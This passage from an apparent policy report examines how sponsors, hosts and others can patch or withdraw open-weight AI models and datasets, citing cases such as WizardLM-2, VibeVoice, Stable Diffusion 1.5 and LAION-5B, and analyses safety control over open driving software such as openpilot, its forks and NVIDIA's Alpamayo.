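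A sponsor can act earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This cannot repair a model that people have already copied, but it can make the next one safer in a way that is harder to reverse, because anyone who wants the missing capability has to teach it to the model instead of just removing a safeguard.

Several teams have had promising results with filtering training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models whose developers tried to correct them afterwards, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats with a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and O'Brien worked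 on both the experiment and the survey that describes it, but the survey also covers failures.

One of those failures was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI's researchers found their version of filtering ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much effort they spent removing it. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills with both harmful and beneficial uses, such as finding security flaws. Removing everything about attacking computers would probably also make a model poor at defending them.

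A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when the answer was in a text supplied with the question. This limit of filtering matters more as people connect models to search engines and document collections. Specialists usually search better than novices, so a model without background knowledge may search worse, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

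Someone can also teach the missing material to the model later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder by suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. They used medicine as a harmless test subject and a small model with one billion parameters. To predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their model needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as one made with filtering alone. That increase matters only if the model made with filtering alone already needed substantial retraining. Casper and colleagues caution that even thousands of steps of retraining can be quick and cheap, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain the necessary data.

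Filtering also has practical problems. Internet text is in many languages, automatic filters make mistakes, and a developer may discover a serious mistake only at the end of a long, expensive training run. Researchers are exploring an alternative in which the developer trains selected capabilities into separate parts of the model and withholds those parts at release, but they have shown this only on a small scale.

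The sponsor decides almost entirely on its own whether to filter, so if it relies on patching later, it gives up the stage at which it has the most control.

### Who else can patch

Others besides the sponsor can fix an open-weight model. Modifiers are usually best placed to fix their own derivatives, since they have the data and methods used to make them. Cursor, for example, could correct Composer 2 without waiting for Moonshot. But a volunteer who uploaded a derivative two years ago may have lost interest, and then no one may be maintaining the version that people use. Groups that repackage popular models can help by promptly replacing their copies when the sponsor issues a fix.

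Outsiders can make patches too. Arif and colleagues need only a safer model's answers to train their patch, and that model can come from a different company. A university or security firm could therefore publish a fix for a model its sponsor had abandoned. Deployers would have to decide whether to trust the fix and would still have to install it.

Hosts can warn people about a faulty model, direct them to a corrected one, or stop offering the old file. Warnings alone have had limited effect. Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in 5,040 software projects on GitHub, although some were test models never meant for real products. A warning on a model's page does not automatically appear in the software that uses the model. Companies that run open models for customers have more power because they can replace the model on their own servers for all of them at once.

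The makers of the software that loads and runs models can fix some faults without changing the weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers tended to rely on the software's default settings, and that some deliberately switched protections off. In the recurring code patterns, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from. Once installed, a new version with safer defaults could therefore protect many people who never think about safety.

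That condition is serious, given how few Ollama servers upgraded. Cloud companies may be able to help, because ten of them accounted for almost 47% of the exposure that Xu and colleagues recorded. They could warn their customers and change the default setup so that strangers cannot reach a new server. Changing the default would help because Ollama has no built-in check on who is sending requests.

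Software of this kind can prevent a stranger from taking over a server or prevent a model file from running hidden code. It cannot prevent anyone from using a model's dangerous abilities, because they can run the same weights in other programs.

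## Withdrawing a released model or dataset

A sponsor that cannot patch a dangerous model, or regrets publishing it, may try to withdraw it. News reports usually say the company "pulled" or "deleted" the model, but those words can refer to any of four acts, each of which depends on different people.

| Act | Who can do it | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the official download | The sponsor, or the host of the page | New users have to get the files elsewhere. Existing copies keep working |
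| Ending the licence | The sponsor, if the licence allows it | Further use becomes unlawful, but the files still work |
| Asking hosts to delete copies | Anyone can ask, and each host decides | Public copies become harder to find. Private ones remain |
| Recalling copies in use | The sponsor can ask, or demand it under a contract, but only the holders can delete their files | Use ends wherever the holders comply |

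The sponsor can remove the official download in minutes, and this is the only step fully within its power. Whether it can end the licence depends on the terms it chose at release. Meta can revoke its Llama licence, for example, whereas NVIDIA's 2026 agreement makes users' rights irrevocable. A recall requires the sponsor to find every holder and persuade them all to delete their files. When weights are freely downloadable, neither the sponsor nor a government that orders a withdrawal has a list of holders.

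### Microsoft's two withdrawals

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority quotes the team's apology for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar text. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, but the team applied this rule only after the weights were public.

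By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had also started offering the model and kept offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest after the withdrawal, as Reddit users asked for a model they presumed was toxic.

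OctoAI then arranged a toxicity test, which Microsoft's team had missed. Vijil, a testing firm, scored WizardLM-2 at 98.33 out of 100, where higher means less toxic, compared with 89.46 for its base model, Mixtral, and 92.93 for an older instruction-trained Mixtral. OctoAI wanted customers for the model and Vijil was its partner, so neither was neutral. Still, the results suggest that the withdrawn model was less toxic than its freely available base model. Microsoft withdrew it because its team had skipped a procedure, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

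Microsoft's other withdrawal followed actual misuse. On August 25, 2025, it released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, carries a statement dated September 5 that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. In an earlier version of the statement, preserved in a copy of the page, Microsoft (2025) said the page would stay disabled until the company was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met that condition, because other people already had the files.

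The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft took down the larger version's weights and disabled the smaller version's online demo, but it still links to the smaller version's weights. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed about 35,000 downloads of those weights.

Anyone who wants the rest can get it from a mirror, a copy that someone else keeps available. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* offers both versions along with the deleted code. The larger version's weights come from a copy that a user uploaded on September 4. AEmotion Studio says Microsoft's MIT licence still applies even though Microsoft has stopped supplying the model, and that is probably right, since the licence has no clause that lets the author end it.

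AEmotion Studio also states that Microsoft's protections are part of the weights and survive in its copy. It lists a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and request logging. The logging, at least, cannot be part of the weights, because it has to run on a server.

Microsoft's next release, a real-time voice model published in December 2025, was limited to preset voices. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft held back the component needed to create new ones, whereas the withdrawn model could clone a voice from a short recording. Microsoft's page listed 649,000 downloads for the restricted model, over 18 times as many as for the older one. The comparison is loose because the two models have different uses, but it suggests that many people will download a safer version if the sponsor makes it easy to get.

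### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month. It was also a common tool for making sexual images of children. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes asking Hugging Face and another host, Civitai, why they still offered it. Hugging Face did not answer directly, and then on August 29 the model disappeared from its official page.

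Hugging Face told the authors that it had not taken the model down. Runway, which had created this version, had removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. One of the authors had contacted Runway a few days earlier, so the timing suggests outside pressure played a part. But in its statement, Runway gave deployers no safety reason to stop using the model.

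Civitai kept its copy and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, an account called SD v1.5 was offering the same model by September 7. Its page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. These appear to be monthly figures, since a running total could not fall.

### Gemma and AI Studio

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, was narrower still. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a criminal allegation against her. On November 1, 2025, Google said in a post quoted by Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* (2025) that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest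 trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google stopped offering Gemma on the website but kept it available to developers through its API. The weights also remained downloadable.

In another letter on November 21, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn argued that the removal "does nothing" to stop developers who have already built the same weights into their own applications. She was right about those applications. But the problem Google had described was that the public was using a model meant for developers as a source of facts, and closing the easiest way to do that was a reasonable response.

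In the letter, Blackburn also demands that Google shut its models down until it can control them. Google could shut down Gemini, its main closed model, but not the copies of Gemma on other people's computers. By Blackburn's account, Gemini did not invent the allegation when asked the same question.

### LAION-5B and its replacement

The non-profit LAION carried out a more thorough withdrawal. Its LAION-5B dataset was a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. According to LAION (2024), the organization took down the dataset and every derivative it knew of and could reach, and urged all users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. It had heard about the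 findings only a day earlier, from a journalist, and complained that this had delayed its response.

LAION then had to find the harmful links without opening them. It had already computed a hash of each image, a short code that identifies a file. Thiel and child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of known abuse images, and LAION removed all 2,236 entries that matched. It believes more than half of those links no longer worked.

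On August 30, 2024, LAION released the revised dataset as Re-LAION-5B. Users must state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading it. One version leaves out about 65 million entries from the original, and a stricter one leaves out 176 million, including most sexual content.

LAION also gave holders of the old dataset a way to clean their copies, by comparing them with the new list and deleting any links that are not on it. The harmful links are mixed in with millions of harmless ones, so the comparison does not reveal which are harmful. This method comes closer to a recall than anything Microsoft, Runway or Google did, because it dealt with copies already in other people's hands. It still depended on those people choosing to act, and LAION does not know how many did.

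### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

To measure how much use of older datasets continued after withdrawal, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had gone offline in April 2019 after critics objected to how their creators had collected the images and how others were using them.

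| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data still available | Yes, from two archives | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub projects still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year after they were withdrawn. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not find every derivative and did not count use outside published research.

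The DukeMTMC figures are especially discouraging. Removing a download can at most make the original unavailable, and that had apparently happened, yet researchers used DukeMTMC data more often than they used MS-Celeb-1M. They worked mainly with derivatives, such as a set of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras.

Peng and colleagues think unclear announcements contributed to this. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking Duke University's research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. Neither dataset's page told visitors to stop using the data. When Microsoft removed the MS-Celeb-1M page, it also took down the official copy of the licence, which had prohibited redistributing the dataset.

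Other datasets have kept circulating after they were withdrawn. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls them "zombie datasets" and cites research that traced six popular examples. It warns that a withdrawn dataset can also remain inside a larger one, where users may not know it is there.

Warnings about withdrawn material are easily lost when it is copied, as retracted scientific papers show. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, almost a third, in peS2o, a collection of research papers used to train language models. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The journals had published their corrections, but a model trained on peS2o would usually get only the faulty paper.

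### Why a trained model keeps what it learned

Even if every copy of a dataset disappeared, models already trained on it would behave as before, because each example changes the weights slightly during training and the model then runs without the example. To get the model that would have existed without some harmful examples, a developer has to train again on the remaining data, which can cost about as much as the original training. Casper and colleagues report that once a model has absorbed knowledge, developers find it hard to remove by other means.

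Removing all copies of LAION-5B's images takes a further step because the dataset consisted of links. A developer who had downloaded the images would still have them after deleting the list of links, and would still have any model trained on them after deleting the images.

The Stanford report recommended that companies stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When the cleaned dataset appeared, Thiel praised it but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The organisation that withdraws a dataset usually cannot withdraw the models trained on it. LAION controlled its dataset and Runway controlled the official page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but neither controlled the derivatives on Civitai.

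### Deletion clauses in driving datasets

Companies that publish driving data often keep far more legal power over it than sponsors keep over model weights. The recordings show real streets and people, so a company may have to remove someone's image after release. It may also want to keep rivals from using the data.

NVIDIA's licence for its main driving dataset is the strictest of these. The dataset, released in October 2025, contained 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries. Anyone could request it on Hugging Face, but only after accepting terms that make a recall possible on paper:

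- Permission is revocable and expires 12 months after download. It ends earlier if the user breaks the terms or takes part in a lawsuit against NVIDIA over the data.
- Users may not share the dataset, and they must keep track of where every copy or portion is stored.
- They must delete it when NVIDIA notifies them in writing, and an email is enough. If NVIDIA issues a new version, it can require them to switch and delete the old one.
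- When the agreement ends, they must destroy all copies and, if asked, certify in writing that they have done so.

NVIDIA's contract terms thus address most of the problems that made the other withdrawals fail. NVIDIA can reach the holders, forbid mirrors and set an end date for every copy. Its power to replace versions may already matter. The original release had 310,895 clips, but *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a 2026 dataset NVIDIA made from part of it under the same licence, gives the original's size as 306,152. NVIDIA does not explain the difference there. If it removed the missing clips for privacy reasons, for example, it could require earlier users to delete them too.

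The licence still relies on users to comply. It gives NVIDIA no right to inspect their computers, and a false certificate would be hard to detect. The duty to destroy copies covers only the dataset, so the clause does not require a company to discard a driving model it trained during the 12 months.

NVIDIA uses different terms for some of its data. Another of its dataset agreements, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, has no fixed end date but lets either side terminate on 30 days' notice. The user then has 14 days to delete the data, except for certain copies it may keep.

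Waymo, the robotaxi company, goes further by extending its terms to models. Its Open Dataset is for non-commercial use, but users may distribute models trained on it. Under Waymo's *License Agreement*, if someone uses such a model commercially or otherwise breaks the agreement, the rights to the model become void, and everyone who received it must delete both the model and the data. A recipient who did nothing wrong could therefore lose a model because of someone else's breach. Waymo would first have to learn of the breach and find the recipients, who may have received the model through several other people. In *Ev-Waymo*, the Hugging Face user mickeykang republished a sample of the dataset with a notice that Waymo's terms still apply. If someone copies the sample without the notice, the next person to receive it has no indication that the terms exist.

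Motional, another self-driving company, offers its datasets free for non-commercial academic use and sells licences to businesses. Its *nuPlan* dataset, with about 1,282 hours of driving, is covered by both a standard Creative Commons licence and separate terms of use. The Creative Commons licence has no expiry date, cannot be revoked for anyone who follows it, and does not require users to delete the data. It also lets people share the data for non-commercial purposes, so academic mirrors could lawfully continue under that licence if Motional took down its own download.

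NVIDIA's restrictions will make it hard for researchers to reproduce each other's results, because they cannot share the data or keep it beyond a year. A dataset on these terms is open only in the sense that many people may apply for it.

### What hosts can do

Sponsors of freely licensed models have no such contract, so they depend on hosts. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web software project Drupal, lists what a host controls: the information it displays about a model's origin, the security checks it runs on uploaded files, and the limits it sets on access.

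A sponsor that asks a host to remove someone else's copy has a stronger case if the copy breaches the original licence. American copyright law generally protects hosts from liability for users' uploads if they promptly remove infringing files after the owner complains, so hosts have good reason to comply. Meta put similar legal pressure on Heretic, although it sent its notice to the project itself. But an MIT or Apache licence lets anyone republish a model. Microsoft could ask Hugging Face to remove the VibeVoice mirrors as a favour or under the site's rules on harmful content, but it would struggle to argue that they infringe its copyright.

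Hosts can act before any harm occurs by gating a download, which means requiring people to log in and accept conditions before they receive the files. NVIDIA and LAION both do this. A gate discourages casual misuse and can leave a record of who downloaded the files, which a sponsor would need in order to warn them later. It does not stop an approved user from passing the files on.

A host can remove a model only from its own site. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. Users had made pornography with many of them without the subjects' consent. Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors and gave uploaders a short period before removal, which was fair to users but also gave them time to copy the models. Users organised on Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than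 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a rival site.

Two hosts that shared a list of banned files could block this kind of transfer by comparing hashes, much as LAION did with images. This would catch only exact copies, because compressing or retraining a model changes its files. Hosts would also have to agree on what to ban, and Runway's model shows how widely they can disagree. Even if they agreed, a ban would not affect files on private computers or in file-sharing networks such as Academic Torrents, where MS-Celeb-1M remained available.

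### Is it worth withdrawing a model that people have already copied?

Sceptics can cite every case above to argue that withdrawing a release only protects the sponsor's reputation, because it cannot stop misuse and makes honest use harder. A single surviving copy is enough to put the release back into circulation, and determined misusers will look for one, just as they would keep an unpatched version. The publicity can also increase demand, as it did with WizardLM-2. Meanwhile, law-abiding users lose the official documentation and any future fixes.

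This argument is largely right about people who intend serious harm. It is weaker for people who use whatever is easiest to find, because some of them will give up if the obvious link does not work.

The only real numbers on this are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they are ambiguous. Downloads fell about 60%, from more than six million a month on the official page to 2.36 million on the main mirror 15 months later, but the model was getting old and other mirrors existed. Downloads of a companion model on the same mirror fell from 3.31 million to 476,000 between April and November 2025, long after Runway's withdrawal, so downloads can evidently collapse for unrelated reasons. The withdrawal may have reduced casual use, but the figures don't show by how much.

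Withdrawing a model is a small obstacle for someone who already knows which model they want. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on Hugging Face's forum why the official page had stopped working, another user replied with the address of a mirror.

That exchange also shows that a withdrawal can fail to warn users. The user got an error message that gave no reason, and assumed the problem was with their account. A company running the model in a product would have learned just as little. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that when creators withdraw a dataset, the host should keep the original page but replace the files with a notice explaining why they were withdrawn and what users should do. People who follow an old link would then see the warning. The same approach would work equally well for models.

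Warnings matter most to deployers, who usually want to avoid harm and have customers to answer to. LAION gave its users a reason, an instruction to delete their copies, and eventually a replacement. Runway's explanation, and Microsoft's for MS-Celeb-1M, gave users no reason to delete their copies.

Ending official distribution has some value even if other hosts keep their copies up. The sponsor's page is usually the most trusted source and the one that tutorials and software point to, so people make more irretrievable copies the longer it stays up. Quick removal limits these copies, although people had already copied WizardLM-2 within a few hours.

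Complete withdrawal can also hinder research. Peng and colleagues quote the scholars Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who warned that when a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer study the systems that learned from it. Nor can they study a model that remains in products after its official page is gone. A sponsor could avoid this by closing the public download but giving vetted researchers access to the files.

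## Who controls safety in open driving software

A sponsor that withdraws a language model must rely on other people to delete their copies. Driving software is just as easy to copy, but it cannot hurt anyone on the road until someone installs it in a car. Governments can identify carmakers, and many governments can order them to carry out repairs.

A driving stack is the full set of software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls the vehicle. Openpilot, from comma.ai, is a limited stack that assists a driver, who must keep watching the road (Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation). Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware aim for Level 4, where a car drives itself under certain conditions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of large models that other companies can use to make smaller driving models for Level 4 cars.

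| | openpilot | Alpamayo | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes to the official version? | comma.ai | NVIDIA | Baidu | Maintainers, under a foundation |
| Who sets the safety limits in the car? | comma.ai, within limits the carmaker built in | The carmaker | Whoever builds or converts the vehicle | Whoever builds or converts the vehicle |
| Who can stop a modified version? | comma.ai can ban it from its servers, and a regulator can act against sellers | The carmaker or a regulator | The vehicle's operator or a regulator | The vehicle's operator or a regulator |
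| Who must fix a fault in cars on the road? | comma.ai for devices it sells, but unclear for forks | The carmaker | The vehicle's maker | The vehicle's maker |

### How openpilot limits its neural network

comma.ai sells a $999 device, the comma four, that sits on the windscreen and plugs into the car's internal network. Its cameras film the road, and openpilot's neural network uses the images to work out where the car should go. In some cars openpilot then controls both steering and speed. In others it only keeps the car in its lane and leaves braking to the factory cruise control, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains.

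The network's commands reach the car through a separate controller called the panda, which runs its own small safety program. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda has an on-off setting that determines whether it lets control messages through. The driver turns this setting on by switching on cruise control, and turns it off immediately by cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake. While the setting is off, the panda blocks control messages whatever the network outputs.

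The panda also limits how strong a command can be. Under the limits on comma.ai's *Safety* page, the strongest steering command would take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.8, so a car in the middle of its lane would reach the edge in roughly that time. An attentive driver may be able to take over in that time, but one looking at a phone probably cannot. openpilot therefore also monitors the driver through a camera and sounds an alert when the driver seems distracted.

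The limits that carmakers build into a car's steering provide further protection. They still apply because openpilot uses only the kinds of message that carmakers designed for driver assistance.

This division lets comma.ai replace the neural network without rewriting the safety code. The release announcement *openpilot 0.11* describes a driving model that comma.ai trained entirely in a simulation generated by neural networks. Nobody can predict everything such a model might do, but the panda limits its commands just as it limited those of earlier models.

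comma.ai cannot stop owners from changing the panda's own program, however. The official version disables some permissive modes, but comma.ai's description of the firmware explains that people can use them by compiling and installing their own build. That takes more skill than leaving the filter off a language model, and the carmaker's limits remain in place.

A more serious gap is that the safety code can limit what openpilot does but cannot make it act when it should. If a car has stopped in the lane ahead and the driver is not looking, doing nothing leads to a crash. comma.ai's post argues that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option" because the driver remains responsible. That is a good reason to block a sudden swerve, but it does not hold when the driver is not looking and the car needs to brake.

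Braking limits involve the same trade-off. They prevent a mistaken command from stopping the car abruptly in fast traffic, but they also lengthen openpilot's stopping distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the limit is 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs 30² / (2 × 3.5), or about 129 metres, to stop. A driver who brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 56 metres. If a stopped car comes into view 100 metres ahead, openpilot cannot brake in time to avoid a collision that a quick driver could prevent.

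### The rules for forks

openpilot's MIT licence lets anyone publish a modified version, and comma.ai's device makes it easy to install one. The instructions for an earlier device, reproduced by the Korean fork Apilot, tell owners that they can enter the web address of a fork during setup instead of the official one.

comma.ai sets three conditions for forks:

- They must not disable or weaken driver monitoring.
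- They must not disable or weaken the checks on excessive steering, braking and acceleration.
- If they change the safety code, they must give up the openpilot trademark, keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their changes and pass them all.

comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers. Modifiers may change almost everything else, including the neural network, the display and the sensors. The older post on the safety model simply told them to leave the panda code alone, so the current rules are more permissive about safety code as long as it passes the tests.

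Apilot, made for Hyundai and Kia cars, is on comma.ai's list of unsafe forks. Another fork, sunnypilot, commits its official versions to comma.ai's policy in *Prohibited Safety Modifications*.

| | Apilot | sunnypilot |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Changed. Its developers think this is probably why comma.ai listed it | Forbids weakening it |
| Safety code in the panda | Changed | Official versions follow comma.ai's policy |
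| When the driver releases the brake | Can switch cruise control on | Forbids switching speed control back on automatically |
| comma.ai's servers | Bans devices that upload data | Uploads driving data by default |

The difference in braking could easily matter on the road, because a driver who has just braked for a hazard may not expect the car to accelerate when they lift their foot. Apilot's README also includes a warning that, in cars with factory wiring, one mode turns off the car's automatic emergency braking. comma.ai's published conditions for forks do not mention the factory systems that a fork might replace.

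The ban is a fairly mild penalty. It cuts a device off from the service where drivers review their recorded trips, but Apilot's warnings don't mention any loss of steering or braking. Owners can also turn off data uploads, so comma.ai may never learn which software some of them use. When comma.ai bans a device, it also loses driving data it could have used to train its next model.

The rules may influence fork developers more than individual owners, because a developer who wants many users has good reason to keep access to comma.ai's services. By its own account, sunnypilot also enforces the policy itself by banning offending forks and devices from its channels, but in its introduction it promises only to follow the rules "as accurately as possible".

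### The regulator's letter in 2016

comma.ai originally planned to sell a finished product, the comma one. On October 27, 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent the company a letter and a formal demand for information. The agency was investigating whether the device complied with federal regulations, and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect, Fortune (2016) reported. comma.ai had until November 10 to answer 15 questions or face a fine of $21,000 a day, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016).

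In a passage of its letter quoted in The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), NHTSA strongly encouraged comma.ai to delay sales of the comma one "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", but did not ban it. George Hotz, the company's founder, cancelled the product the next day. He complained that the agency had opened with threats, and wrote that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers".

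Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA was not trying to shut comma.ai down and had asked only for the assurance of safety it expected from the whole industry. The wording of NHTSA's letter supports that reading. Even so, a request for information was enough to keep the comma one off the market, because a single company planned to make it and NHTSA could contact that company directly.

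comma.ai now sells a device and publishes the driving software separately. The notice that comes with openpilot describes it as alpha-quality research software and states that it is "NOT A PRODUCT". That description has not kept the regulator away.

### The 2026 investigation

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into openpilot and three generations of comma.ai's devices, about 30,000 units. It listed five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles. Three people died and as many as 11 were injured, as Lambert (2026) also reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. NHTSA's initial view was that openpilot may not adequately detect and respond to such vehicles, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026).

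At least one of the fatal crashes may have involved a fork, a third-party version of openpilot. In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 reportedly running a fork called FrogPilot hit an empty police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. Two rear passengers in the Toyota died, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), and comma.ai had not responded to requests for comment.

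NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. 汽车商业评论 points out that a device can be switched on without openpilot controlling the car. The problem is not unique to open software. Regulators have investigated Tesla and Ford over crashes involving their driver-assistance systems, and such systems have long struggled with stationary vehicles. comma.ai's website warned that a vehicle stopped in the same lane could affect openpilot's performance.

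Following comma.ai's rules might not have prevented the Louisiana crash. Those rules address inattentive drivers and excessive commands, whereas the suspected fault is a failure to slow down. Working driver monitoring could have alerted a distracted driver, but a fork can pass every safety test and still fail to detect a parked police car.

comma.ai could probably do more to control forks than it does. It makes the device and the installer, so it could block software that had not passed the safety tests. This would cost it some of the openness that attracts its users, and determined owners could get round it. 快科技 reports that some already run openpilot on a phone instead of buying the device.

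### Alpamayo's models stay in the data centre

NVIDIA does not intend the published Alpamayo models to drive cars directly. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* gives the model's peak memory use on a data-centre chip as about 72 gigabytes, more than the 64 gigabytes in DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars.

Carmakers can instead use Alpamayo to train a smaller model, a process called distillation. A developer gives Alpamayo recordings of real driving, and for each scene it produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation. The smaller model learns to imitate Alpamayo's output or its internal processing. The developer then compresses the smaller model, tests it and installs it in the car. Developers can also use Alpamayo to label their own recordings or grade a smaller model's decisions.

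NVIDIA presented the first Alpamayo model as a research tool when it announced Alpamayo in January 2026. On August 4 it released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use under the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence. It also extended the same terms to the earlier models. Companies can now sell cars containing distilled models "without further permission from NVIDIA", according to the NVIDIA developer blog. Some older model cards still describe the models as non-commercial, but NVIDIA treats the new licence as the one that applies.

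NVIDIA therefore no longer decides which companies may put an Alpamayo student model on the road. The carmaker decides how to train the model, what limits to put on it and when it is ready.

NVIDIA's published test results cannot answer that last question because they are for the teacher model. In NVIDIA's driving simulator, AlpaSim, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the previous model. The ranges overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. A much smaller student could also fail in scenes that its teacher handles well.

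The written explanations may help engineers work out whether a failure began in the model's perception, reasoning or actions. However, a plausible explanation may not describe the real cause of a manoeuvre. NVIDIA trained the first Alpamayo model to make its reasoning and actions agree more closely and reported a 37% improvement in consistency, which shows that the two had not always matched.

### What NVIDIA still supplies

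NVIDIA has kept much of what a carmaker needs to turn the weights into a product. It sells DRIVE AGX Thor and the certified operating system that runs on it, and offers Halos, a safety system whose validation tools can use Alpamayo's explanations. It publishes AlpaSim as open source.

Training data also gives NVIDIA influence. The company trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of driving video, which it keeps private. Its public driving dataset is far smaller, and the licence allows its use only for developing vehicles with NVIDIA technology.

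NVIDIA also decides what the next model will be like. It released three generations of Alpamayo in eight months, so a carmaker that relies on the teacher model may have to choose between keeping an ageing version and repeating its own training and tests. Chipmakers that depended on Meta's PyTorch were in a similar position, though a carmaker may keep using the weights it has and may run its student model on another company's chip. A carmaker can lawfully leave NVIDIA, but replacing the tools could be expensive.

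There is no record yet of how this division of responsibility works when a car has a fault. Alpamayo had more than 600,000 downloads by August 2026, but NVIDIA's director of autonomous vehicle research warned against treating downloads as evidence of use in production cars. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation

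Baidu publishes Apollo and has the final say over its official version, including which changes to merge and when to release them. Autoware's maintainers make those decisions under a non-profit foundation, but Tier IV, the company behind Autoware's development, may still have a strong influence. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) call the project "Tier IV's Autoware" in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*.

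Tier IV would have practical control of Autoware if it employed most of the project's maintainers, as Buoyant does at Linkerd. To find out, researchers would need to count how many of Autoware's changes each company's employees approve. The studies of Autoware's faults classify the code and its repairs but don't classify the employers of the people who approved them.

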